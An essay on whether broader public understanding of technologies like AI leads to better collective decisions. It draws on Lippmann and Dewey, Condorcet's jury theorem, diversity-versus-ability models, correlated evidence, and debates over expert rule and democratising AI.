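# Would Wider Public Understanding of Advanced Technology and Its Risks Lead to Better Collective Decisions?

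## What the question asks, and what counts as an improvement

Societies have to make collective decisions about technologies that few of their members have studied, such as nuclear energy and artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who write about humanity's long-term future hope that these decisions would be better if much of the public understood the problems: voters would ask for sensible precautions, politicians would supply them, and disasters would become less likely. Others, many of them just as worried about the technologies, expect that wider understanding would change little and that more public attention would do damage.

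The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a well-known attempt to draw attention to a problem of this kind, is about machines that would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. In an interview with Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom named three aims for the book. He wanted more people to notice that success in AI research would arguably be the most important event in human history and might carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He wanted to break the problem of controlling such machines into pieces small enough for researchers to work on. He also wanted to give a more realistic picture of the future to anyone deciding where scarce research and attention should go.

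By the time of the interview, a few years after publication, he thought he had achieved his aim of drawing attention. He told Fitch that the area no longer needed more concern, and that the difficulty was channeling the concern in a constructive direction. He could imagine AI developers feeling vilified, uniting against their critics, and denying every risk to avoid giving those critics arguments to use. The people he mentioned as having changed their minds were technical people, funders and other influential figures in AI, and the reader he had written for was an earlier version of himself. The claim that a similar change among millions of voters would help needs its own evidence.

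### Hearing, attending, understanding, and knowing that others know

People often use "awareness" for four different things. The first and least demanding is having heard of a problem, as when someone recognises the phrase "AI risk" but could say little more about it. The second is public attention, which political scientists call salience. It is how much people notice an issue and how much weight they give it, whether or not they understand it. The third is shared public understanding, a roughly accurate grasp of the problem across a large part of the public. For AI, this might include knowing that developers train systems on data instead of writing out each rule of behaviour, so they cannot learn what a new system will do just by reading its code. The fourth is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. It matters when people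 will act only if they expect others to act too.

Any of these can increase without the others. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the American journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the railroads of his day published their accounts, but almost nobody read them apart from some executives, bankers, regulators and shippers. Anyone could get the facts, but the public neither paid attention to them nor understood them. A scare can fix a whole country's attention on a danger that most people describe wrongly. Every engineer in a firm may privately know that a product is unsafe while supposing that the others think it fine, so they all understand the danger but it isn't common knowledge among them. Poll figures for public concern about AI in 2026, however high, are mostly evidence of attention.

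### Why some future problems are hard for any public

People learn about most dangers from past cases, but a new technology may have none. Bostrom told Fitch that humanity has a long record of surviving volcanoes, asteroids and storms, but no record of surviving capabilities it has yet to invent. When Fitch asked for an example of a coherent safety regime that came before a destructive technology, the closest Bostrom came was a failed attempt. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a fission chain reaction could lead to a bomb, and he tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on fission. Fear that Hitler would get a bomb first then led Szilard and others to alert President Roosevelt, which led to the Manhattan Project and eventually the Cold War arms build-up. Bostrom thinks even this case is a poor guide to AI, because nuclear technology is relatively simple to control and its main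 danger is deliberate use, whereas advanced AI might not do what its makers intend. His closest comparison was the rise of *Homo sapiens*, which went badly for the Neanderthals. If that is the best available precedent, citizens can't learn much about AI's risks from past cases.

Technical subjects are harder for the public to understand, and they keep changing. Lippmann read the civics textbooks of the 1920s and concluded that problems appear and change faster than teachers can grasp them, and much faster than they can teach them to children. A pupil who had mastered the American problems of 1925 would be no better equipped for those of 1935. When specialists also dispute the probabilities, trusting them no longer solves the problem, because the layperson first has to decide which specialists to trust, which is nearly as hard as the original question.

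The last difficulty is that the harm may be distant or irreversible. In Lippmann's account, people respond to an evil when it interrupts their ordinary lives, not merely because it exists. The public "will arrive in the middle of the third act", pick a hero and a villain, and leave early. That may be soon enough for a coal strike, but it is too late for a harm that nobody can reverse. Yet Lippmann also thought such questions were the most likely to reach the public, since officials and interested parties settle the easy ones among themselves. "The hardest problems are those which institutions cannot handle", he wrote, and he called them the public's problems.

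### From information to outcome

The hope that wider public understanding will improve collective decisions relies on a causal chain with six stages. Someone has to put accurate information where people will see it, and people have to spend enough time on it to understand it. They then have to weigh it against other things they want, such as new medicines or secure jobs, and form a view of what should be done. Enough of them have to press that view on an official or company with the power to act. The official or company has to make a decision that resembles that view, and the decision has to work even though rival companies and countries may have decided otherwise.

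A gain at one stage can be lost at the next. Suppose that half the voters in a country learn that the danger from an AI system depends more on what it can do than on how human it sounds, and conclude that outside inspectors should test the most capable systems before release. At the next election, both large parties promise "safe AI". One party means inspections and the other means warning labels on chatbots, but their manifestos are too vague for voters to tell which is which. The voters understood the problem and thought it through, but they can't express their preference for inspections by voting.

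Lippmann thought this kind of loss was inherent in mass politics. A voter may have any number of reasons for a choice, but the ballot records only the choice, however intelligent the voter is. Leaders form one will out of many wishes by using symbols, which work through "an intensification of feeling and a degradation of significance". He was describing votes and slogans, though, and people can be more specific in a letter to a legislator or testimony at a hearing, where they can ask for inspections rather than labels.

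Losses along the chain also compound. If each of the five steps between the six stages succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, better information would lead to a better outcome about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are invented, real steps are not independent, and a partial gain can survive where a full one would not. Still, because losses compound, good evidence about a single step, for instance that people learn a great deal from a balanced briefing, settles little about whether better information improves outcomes. Some improvements skip most of the chain. For example, a few researchers might read a book and change what they work on, as Bostrom hoped, without involving voters.

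### Better by which standard?

"Better decisions" can mean at least four things.

- **Accuracy.** The decision fits the facts and serves people's aims as well as the evidence of the time allows.
- **Coordination.** Parties whose choices depend on one another act together, as when rival companies all keep to a safety test that none of them would run alone.
- **Legitimacy.** Those who must live under the decision have good grounds to accept it, including those who wanted something else.
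- **Timeliness.** The decision comes while it can still change what happens.

Accuracy is judged against the evidence available at the time, because luck can make a careful choice end badly or a reckless one end well. With everyday risks, luck averages out over many cases. When a society takes a risk only once, this averaging is impossible, so observers have to judge the decision largely by how people reached it.

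These standards can conflict, because legitimacy often takes time. In Lippmann's example, a man breaks a rule, claims his own rule is better, and says he had no time to ask anyone. The public may excuse this in a real emergency. Otherwise it may fairly condemn him, even if he was right, because no one can expect a new rule to work unless those who live by it have to some degree understood and approved it. Lippmann admitted that there were exceptions in history, where rulers imposed regimes on unwilling peoples who later admired the results. Someone who cares about legitimacy will hesitate to call those regimes successes, even though they count as successes to someone who cares only about accuracy.

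Coordination can make decisions slower and cruder. Lippmann quotes Thomas Jefferson's recollection that the bolder revolutionaries "slackened our pace" so that more cautious colleagues could keep up, which preserved unity but caused delay. Large groups also tend to converge on simple ideas. A crude limit on AI development that every government can check might therefore achieve more than a precise one that only specialists can interpret, although the crude limit will be wrong in more individual cases. A public could also take ten years to reach a sound and widely accepted view of a technology that changes every year, doing well on accuracy and legitimacy but failing on timeliness. Whether wider understanding "helps" depends partly on which of these failures people consider worst.

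### Lippmann and Dewey

The first full statement of the dispute dates from the 1920s. Lippmann served as an intelligence officer in the First World War and, as The Bulwark recounts, saw in France how closely news reporting was tied to the war effort. One chapter of his *Public Opinion* (1922) opens with French generals spending hours on the wording of a press release while a battle goes badly. Lippmann argued in the book that the world is too large and changes too quickly for anyone to know directly, so people act on simplified pictures of it, supplied largely by others. As a remedy, he proposed bodies of experts who would gather facts for officials.

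*The Phantom Public* is more pessimistic. Lippmann cites a study of the 1923 Chicago mayoral election, in which 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted. About a quarter of the non-voters interviewed said they had no interest at all. He did not blame them, because public affairs were his own main interest and he could not keep up either. He distinguished insiders, who are in a position to understand a question and act on it, from outsiders, who are not. He thought everyone was an outsider on nearly every question. Outsiders, he argued, should therefore not try to judge a question on its merits, but should use outward signs to decide whether to support or oppose the people handling it. Widespread protest and disobedience are signs that a rule has failed. In a confused dispute with no precedent, outsiders should look for the party least willing to submit its claims to inquiry.

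Protest and disobedience are of little use against an irreversible harm, because they appear only once a rule is already failing. The test of inquiry applies better to AI, because a person who knows nothing about how AI systems work can still notice which company refuses to let inspectors in.

The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted that the public was confused and that interested parties manipulated it easily. But he argued that nobody could tell how well the public's existing intelligence would serve until inquiry and publicity replaced secrecy and propaganda. Knowledge also becomes easier to use as it becomes part of tools and habits, which is why a mechanic can talk of amperes as Newton could not. Dewey thought experts should do the investigating, while the public need only be able to judge how the findings bear on common concerns. Without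 the public's voice, he warned, experts become a class with private interests and lose sight of the needs they are meant to serve. In his comparison, the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. The comparison is strongest for harms people already feel and weaker for future harms, which nobody has yet experienced.

Later readers have made the contrast between Lippmann and Dewey sharper than it was. According to the description that accompanies Standard Ebooks' *The Public and Its Problems*, they agreed on the problem, but Lippmann preferred a technocratic elite as the remedy. Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, objects that there was no debate, since Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's books favourably and then gave the lectures that became his own book, and Lippmann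 never answered. Scholars in the 1980s and 1990s turned this into a contest. Lippmann also did not want experts to rule. He wanted them to give officials facts and leave policy to the officials. Schudson is persuasive here, but he goes too far in defending Lippmann when he attributes the remark that outsiders are "necessarily ignorant, usually irrelevant and often meddlesome" to critics whom Lippmann was rejecting. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann makes that remark himself, though he rejects the idea that outsiders are born inferior.

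Lippmann thought the causal chain from information to understanding was permanently broken because people have too little time. Dewey thought bad information and poor conditions for discussion had caused much of the break and that improving both could repair it, but neither man could test his view by experiment.

The argument has since split into four positions. Epistemic democrats, who value democratic procedures partly because they tend to find right answers, hold that a large and informed public will often judge better than a few experts. Defenders of expert judgement reply that most people will never have the time or training for hard technical questions, and should choose and dismiss the people who do. Others fear that publicity can draw rivals towards a dangerous technology and turn opinions about it into signs of party loyalty. A fourth group values public understanding less for improving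 judgement than for helping people act together, including by keeping to agreements and noticing when the powerful break them.

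## The case that an informed public judges better than a few experts

The epistemic democrats' best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Call the probability that a single person picks the correct option that person's competence, p. Suppose that everyone has the same competence and that people are right or wrong independently, so that learning that one voter was right tells you nothing about the next. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, a correct majority becomes more likely as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters n, the probability is

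P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of people who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n.

| Competence of each voter | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 37% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Larger groups are more likely to reach the correct answer when each voter is right more often than not. Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members changes the result only if the vote was decided by one. The new pair corrects a wrong result if both vote correctly, and overturns a correct one if both vote wrongly. If each voter's competence, or probability of being right, is p, a correction is p/(1 − p) times as likely as a wrong reversal. At a competence of 0.55 that ratio is 1.22, and the small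 advantage accumulates over hundreds of added pairs. At 0.45 the ratio is 0.82, so adding voters makes the group less likely to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters with a competence of only 0.51 would produce a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

Voters don't have to be equally able for this to work. In very large groups, they only have to be competent on average, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. Suppose that one person in ten knows the answer and everyone else tosses a coin. Average competence is 0.55, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the coin tosses roughly cancel and the informed tenth decides the vote. This version should appeal to a democrat, since most people have little reason to study an issue when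 one vote almost never decides it. But if a popular misconception leaves the other nine tenths right only 44% of the time, average competence falls just below one half and the majority is more likely to be wrong than right.

Condorcet's theorem compares larger and smaller groups whose members are equally able, so it doesn't show that the public beats the experts. Eleven specialists who are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, produce a correct majority 98.8% of the time. That is much better than 101 citizens who are each right 55% of the time, though slightly worse than 1,001 of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unequal competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups judge better, since adding weaker members can make the majority less reliable. The theorem still gives supporters of democracy a reason to think that a large enough group can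 make up for much lower individual ability, provided its members' errors are independent.

### Different minds on one problem

Voting only combines judgements that people already have, but on a hard problem somebody first has to find a good option. Another argument for including many people is that they can help with this search. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled solvers looking for the best of many solutions. Each solver has a few rules for moving from one solution to another, and stops when no rule leads to an improvement. A team works as a relay, with each member starting where the last one got stuck, as *The Logic of Diversity* describes it.

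On average, randomly chosen teams of 10, 20 and 40 solvers beat teams of the best individual performers, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*. The best performers tended to use similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places. "Diversity" here means differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* notes that it does not necessarily mean differences in race, gender or age. Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes the gain to "superadditivity", meaning that methods used together can achieve more than the same methods used separately. This differs from the cancelling of errors in Condorcet's theorem.

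Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which relies on four main assumptions:

- The problem is so hard that no single solver always finds the best solution.
- Every solver is reasonably capable, and never makes a solution worse.
- Whatever inferior solution a team is stuck on, somebody in the population can improve it.
- The pool of candidates is very large, and the teams are not too small.

Under these conditions, a random team will almost surely beat a team of the best performers.

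The political theorist Hélène Landemore built much of *Democratic Reason* (2013) on this result. She argued that a society can't know in advance which problems it will face, so it can't choose the people with the right perspectives. It does better to include many people, because they bring more ways of thinking, or to choose a group by lot when there are too many to talk to one another. For example, a committee of engineers might test a medical AI system only on complete patient records, while a nurse would know that records on a night shift are rarely complete. In Landemore's account, people first deliberate, which improves the options, and then vote, at which point Condorcet's argument applies.

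The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics. One of her complaints is that the theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that somebody can improve any inferior solution, so a random team large enough to contain every kind of solver must reach the best solution. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of the single best kind of solver, and a team of copies gets stuck wherever one of them would. The random team's win is therefore unsurprising, and the proof gives no reason to think that a real electorate contains every kind of solver. A later critique, *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), extends the criticism to Landemore's argument for democracy.

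Thompson also attributed the random teams' success in the simulations to randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that the variety of methods does explain it. But when he, Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the simulated problem, they found that the random teams' advantage could disappear if good solutions tended to lie close together, so that a skilled searcher could learn from nearby ones. Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the simulations for *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show whether or when it does.

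That leaves the democrat with the weaker but still useful claim that a panel of similar experts can get stuck where a more varied group would not. There are two reasons to doubt how far this applies to advanced technology. First, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when people estimated quantities, but the reverse tended to hold for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Second, the relay works only if the team can recognise an improvement when a member offers one. The experiments in *The more the merrier?* suggest that large groups may do worse on complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate. A proposal for controlling a machine more capable than its makers is harder to check than a nurse's point about incomplete records, so a large group might choose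 a worse proposal over a better one.

### What one shared account does to a majority

Both arguments depend on people differing, and a shared public understanding makes them more alike. It can make the majority more accurate by raising everyone's competence, but less accurate by leaving everyone with the same remaining errors.

If 1,001 citizens judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right 99.9% of the time. Suppose schools, newspapers and documentaries then spread a single account of the problem, which everyone accepts and votes by, and that account has an 80% chance of being right. Each citizen is now a better judge, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because the citizens are all right or all wrong together.

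If the same citizens had started with a competence of 0.45, their majority would have been right less than 0.1% of the time, and the account would have raised that to 80%. A ten-point difference in unaided competence therefore determines whether the same public education campaign makes the majority's decisions much worse or much better. The effect also depends on group size. At a competence of 0.55, an independent majority needs about 70 voters to be right 80% of the time, so a committee of thirty would gain from adopting the account, while an electorate would lose.

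The loss in the first case is probably exaggerated, because no real public starts out with fully independent judgements. People already share newspapers, films and political leaders, and a large public of weak judges can lose nearly all the benefit of its size if one person in ten repeats the same source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judges alone, with probability p of being right. In a very large group, if the probability of copying exceeds 1 − 1/(2p), the majority is right only when the leader is. With p at 0.55, the limit is about 9%. When the leader is wrong, only the other 91% can be right, and 55% of 91% is almost exactly half.

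If people who judge for themselves are right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the limit rises to about 29%, so the majority of a large public can still be right when a fifth of the public copies a mistaken account. In that case, 56% of all votes are correct. If the independent judges were right only 55% of the time, 44% of votes would be correct and the majority would be wrong. Education that improves people's own judgement therefore lets a majority overrule a popular mistake, but if education only passes on the approved answer, the majority depends on whether that answer is right.

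### Common evidence

Voters can make the same mistake without copying each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists still read the same bank balance sheets and use the same theories about credit markets. If the balance sheets look healthier than the banks are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. A secret ballot wouldn't help, because it stops one vote from influencing another but doesn't remove a cause that influences them all.

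*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as a jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. Extra jurors correct each other's misreadings of a witness report, but not errors in the report itself. If one body of evidence in ten would mislead even an ideal observer, a jury of any size can be right at most nine times in ten.

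Dietrich and Spiekermann generalise this to everything voters have in common, including theories, discussions and even the weather. They replace Condorcet's single competence with a separate competence for each problem. A problem is easy if people are right on it more than half the time, and difficult if they are right less than half the time. Holding the problem constant also holds the common causes constant, so it is reasonable to treat the remaining differences between voters as independent. The majority in a very large group is then right on the easy problems and wrong on the difficult ones. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% difficult, the majority's reliability approaches 80% as the number of voters grows.

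Larger groups still do better than smaller ones on the way to that limit, but only if problems on which people's competence is a given distance above one half are at least as common as problems on which it is the same distance below. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example that fails this condition. In their example, half of all problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are slightly difficult, with a competence of 0.49. A single person is right 74% of the time. A small group does about as well, because it still gets nearly half of the difficult problems right. A very large group gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so it is right only half the time, less often than a single person.

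This theorem is more modest than Condorcet's but more encouraging for public education. In Condorcet's version, education hardly matters as long as people do slightly better than a coin toss, and discussion seems dangerous because it destroys independence. In the revised version, anything that moves a problem from difficult to easy raises the limit on what the majority can achieve. A campaign that raised competence on one question from 0.49 to 0.51 would barely register in a survey, but in an electorate of millions it would change the majority from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right.

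Relying on the same evidence limits experts too. If the eleven specialists who are each right 80% of the time all rely entirely on the same theory, learned from the same textbooks, their majority is right 80% of the time, not 98.8%. A defender of the public can fairly argue that agreement among experts is often weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged independently. But the public has an advantage here only if it draws on sources the experts don't use. It may not on a subject such as AI, where many people get their information from a few companies and the journalists who cover them.

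### Evidence, methods and conclusions

What a society shares therefore matters a great deal. If a laboratory publishes a report on its test of an AI system, many people can look for gaps in the report, and their individual misreadings tend to cancel. Adding readers doesn't remove a flaw in the test itself, because they all depend on the same test. Further tests may help. If three laboratories with separate methods are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of the three is right about 97% of the time.

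People who share a method, such as checking who paid for a study or whether anyone repeated it, can apply it to different evidence and find different mistakes. A flaw in the method will affect them all, but they can still find things the others did not expect. People who share only a conclusion, such as that the system is safe, have no way to check it. A poll showing that 90% of them accept it adds no information beyond the original laboratory's claim.

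Discussion can improve a group's judgement or harm it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who exchange sources become more alike, but each also reasons from more varied material, which usually improves judgement. It adds that discussion sometimes spreads misleading evidence, or starts a cascade in which people adopt an opinion because others already have. The speed of exchange also seems to matter. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* reports that earlier studies found groups with fewer links between members could do better than closely connected ones, especially on complex tasks. A plausible reason is that people who hear a fairly good answer too early stop looking for a better one. For public understanding of a new technology, this favours several separate inquiries that compare results late over one national campaign with a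 single message.

### Questions with a right answer

Condorcet's argument applies only where one option is correct by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether an AI system would help an untrained person make a dangerous virus is such a question. Whether a country should accept slower progress in medicine for a lower risk of disaster depends partly on how people weigh those things, and some philosophers deny that such questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the theorems need only some standard that exists before the decision, which could be one the society itself has constructed. It treats ambiguity as the more common problem in politics. If half the voters think a ballot on AI is about jobs and half think it is about human extinction, the majority hasn't answered either question.

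A version of the theorem also applies when people vote for what would be best for themselves. If each person is more likely than not to judge this correctly, and their errors are sufficiently independent, the majority will tend to choose what is best for most people. This fits Dewey's remark that the wearer knows where the shoe pinches. But majority voting lets a small benefit to 51% of people outweigh a severe harm to 49%. The theorem also requires people to know their own interests, which is harder when the benefit is immediate and the harm is an unfamiliar risk in twenty years.

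When there are more than two options, voters don't each need to be right more than half the time. A large group will pick the correct option as long as each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one, so with four options, a 30% chance of being right could be enough. But voters can't choose the correct option if it isn't on the ballot, however competent they are. In the earlier example, both parties promised only "safe AI", so nobody could vote for inspections.

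People who are usually right can also miss the rare dangers that matter most. Suppose that one new technology in twenty is catastrophic and that everyone judges all new technologies safe. Each person is right 95% of the time, and so is any majority, but the majority misses every catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem with "incredible truths", which are so specific or unlikely in advance that people fail to recognise them when they hold. The existence of an unprecedented danger is often such a truth. For existential risk, the relevant competence is the probability of recognising a real danger, which can be far below one half even for people who are nearly always right.

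### How to find out which side of one half the public is on

Testing whether the public judges well would require a large set of yes-or-no questions resembling the decisions it actually faces. A general-knowledge quiz would not be enough, since someone can know what a neural network is and still misjudge which systems are dangerous. Researchers would have to choose the questions without knowing how people would answer, ask a random sample of citizens, and wait until the correct answers became clear. They would then calculate the share of people who were right on each question separately, because the average over all the questions could be 74%, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, while the majority was wrong on half of them.

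Researchers would find it harder to get enough questions than enough people. A random sample of 1,000 people measures competence on one question to within about three percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 0.55 from 0.45, but it doesn't measure competence on other questions. To estimate how often the majority is right, researchers need many questions. Even with fifty, an estimate of 80% would be uncertain by about eleven points either way. They would also have to report results separately for the questions where the danger turned out to be real, and there might be only two or three of those among the fifty.

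To find out whether a shared understanding helps, researchers would need to repeat the exercise with people who had learned about the subject. They could give some groups a common briefing and others briefings from separate sources, then compare how often people answered correctly and how often they got the same questions wrong. A common briefing might raise the average score but reduce the number of questions the majority gets right.

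Researchers cannot check people's judgments about the largest risks against outcomes, because a catastrophe that showed who was right would also prevent them from completing the study. They can instead test people on smaller predictions, such as whether a system will pass a particular safety test or whether criminals will misuse it within a year. This assumes that people who judge these well would also judge an unprecedented danger well, but learning to spot a chatbot's mistakes may teach the public very little about a system that rarely makes them.

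## The case for leaving hard technical questions to experts

A majority's reliability depends on its members' judgement, and defenders of expert judgement doubt that most people will ever have good reason to study a subject like AI. The American economist Anthony Downs gave the classic explanation in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Becoming informed about politics takes time, and the person who does it gains almost nothing, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Political scientists call staying uninformed for this reason "rational ignorance".

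Suppose a country votes on whether to require safety tests for AI systems, and the better choice is worth $1,000 to each of its 100 million people. One voter has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote. If she reads about AI for twenty hours, her chance of picking the better option rises from 50% to 70%. Her expected personal gain from the reading is

1/10,000,000 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $0.00002,

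or two thousandths of a cent. The expected gain to the whole country is 100 million times as large, or $2,000. Her twenty hours are a bargain for society but a waste of time for her, unless she enjoys the reading or cares a good deal about strangers.

Downs's argument explains why people don't learn, but it doesn't show whether they could. People have far more reason to listen when their vote is one of twelve than when it is one of millions. This is part of the appeal of mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen by lot to hear evidence, as a middle course.

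### Errors that lean one way

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' mistakes do not cancel out in a large electorate, as random guesses roughly would, because most of the mistakes lean the same way. He used a 1996 survey in which about 1,500 Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions. Compared with the economists, the public underrated markets and dealings with foreigners, worried too much about labour-saving machines and efficiency gains, and was too pessimistic about the economy.

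Caplan tested whether economists disagree with the public because they have comfortable jobs and an ideology of their own. He estimated how members of the public would answer if they had an economist's education but kept their own income, job security and politics. Most of the gap disappeared in these estimates, so he concluded that self-interest and ideology explained only a small part of it. He extended Downs's explanation to account for the public's errors, arguing that a false belief about trade harms a single voter no more than ignorance does, so people can keep whichever beliefs they find comforting.

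If Caplan is right about labour-saving machines, the same bias could lead voters to demand protection from AI for existing jobs while neglecting rarer but worse dangers. But his method requires a group whose answers can serve as the standard. Economists agree fairly closely about the benefits of trade, whereas AI experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can use his method to measure the public's error on that question.

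### Weighting votes or moving the decision

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that political power should depend partly on knowledge. He divides citizens into "hobbits", who care little about politics, "hooligans", who follow it like sports fans and reject contrary evidence, and "vulcans", who base their views on evidence. He thinks most people are close to one of the first two types. He argues mainly by analogy with juries. A defendant can fairly object to a conviction by jurors who ignored the evidence or couldn't follow it. An electorate also imposes its decisions on people who cannot refuse them, so Brennan thinks they too have a claim to competent judges. The remedies he considers include requiring people to pass an exam before they can vote and giving extra votes to those who pass one.

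Someone would have to write the exam, and every government would have an interest in the questions. Pass rates would also differ between social groups, so the exam could exclude the people who, in Dewey's phrase, know where the shoe pinches. Many hooligans would pass, since a person can know an AI bill in detail and still dismiss all evidence against his own side. An exam on how AI systems work would also favour people who build them for a living.

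Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, wanted to change who handles one class of decisions without changing voting. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he described a case from his own court about a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. No children played at the site because it was a swamp, but it was already clean enough for a child to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. One company was fighting an order to spend about $9.3 million on burning more of the soil, which would have raised the figure to 245 days.

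Breyer blamed inconsistent risk regulation on a cycle that starts when a vivid hazard alarms the public and Congress responds with rigid laws. Regulators, working with uncertain science, then add one cautious assumption to another. The resulting rules are so inconsistent that the public trusts regulators less and demands stricter laws. He proposed a small group of career civil servants with experience in several health and environmental agencies, and with enough prestige and political insulation to resist short-lived public alarm. They would compare risks across programmes and move effort to where it would save the most lives.

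Breyer's proposal works best when a government faces many modest hazards with measurable death rates. An official can then show that the same money would save more lives spent on vaccines than on cleaning up soil. Nobody has comparable figures for AI systems more capable than any yet built, so a politically insulated agency would lack the data that gave his experts their advantage.

Another difficulty is that experts can estimate a risk without knowing whether people should accept it. Suppose they all agreed that developing a certain AI system quickly would bring a cure for Alzheimer's disease ten years sooner, but would carry a 1% chance of killing a billion people. They couldn't decide whether to go ahead from computer science alone, because the decision depends on how to weigh present patients against everyone else, and on whether the people bearing the risk have agreed to it. Governments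 can help by having specialists estimate the probability and elected officials set the limit, but the specialists still make value judgments when they choose which harms to count and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin.

### Reasons specific to AI

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked what good governance would require if machines far more capable than humans were coming this century. They assumed this and did not argue that it was likely. In their view, governments would need unusual technical understanding. A leader who sees AI as a black box, and hears accredited scientists disagree about it, is worse placed than one who roughly understands how it works. Governments might also have to act much faster than they can negotiate and ratify a treaty.

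Old rules and principles would also have to change. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a system so persuasive that it could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, so that a person's consent would no longer offer much protection. They also suggest that political participation might lose some of its value. If an AI system could combine all the evidence scattered among citizens, asking them would do little to make a decision more accurate.

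The paper's requirements don't demand rule by specialists, though this looks like a strong case for it. Bostrom and colleagues allow the governing body to be "individual or collective, centralized or distributed", and they accept slowing development as an alternative to speeding up decisions. They also ask for wisdom, by which they mean reliably getting the most important things roughly right and being able to abandon a mistaken plan. Technical training doesn't guarantee wisdom of this kind. The persuasive machine would be as dangerous to a committee of experts as to an electorate, and perhaps more so, because it would have fewer people to persuade.

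Others oppose wide participation even in decisions about the AI systems that governments and companies already use. *Democratising AI* (2023) separates four meanings of "democratising AI": wider use, wider involvement in development, shared profits and shared governance. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, rejects the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation answers no real need for legitimacy and duplicates existing institutions. He also argues that it uses so many resources that it leads to injustices, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices its supporters care about. For example, a hospital that invited patients to help choose its diagnostic software might hear mainly from those who are free during the day, on questions that a medical regulator already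 examines.

Himmelreich wants the agencies and executives that already make collective decisions to become more democratic. He does not conclude that experts should rule. His proposal is compatible with a well-informed public, which could hold those agencies to account without sitting on their committees.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that results are not all that matters. They think people who build or use AI systems should listen to those the systems affect, because doing so treats them as equals, even if it doesn't improve the result. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. A step-by-step explanation helped participants understand the algorithm but did not make them think it fairer. They did think it fairer when they could discuss and change the division,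 although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Participants may have valued being heard, or they may have found that no better division existed, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge. Either way, an agency that explained its decisions clearly but allowed no reply could have trouble winning acceptance. The stakes in the experiment were small, though, and people who think a catastrophe is near might care more about accuracy.

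Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, regard eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, but accept that democratising it may have real drawbacks. An essay published by Publix concedes that democracies can be slow, capricious and prone to ignoring scientific advice, but argues that control by company boards and technology elites would be worse. Breyer compared voters with career civil servants, but in AI, company executives often make the decisions that voters don't.

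### Which experts?

The people who know most about the newest and most capable AI systems often work for the companies that build them. They can examine a system months before outsiders can, but their salaries and shares depend on its success. It is hard to guess which way this biases them. An employee might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate a system's power to impress investors.

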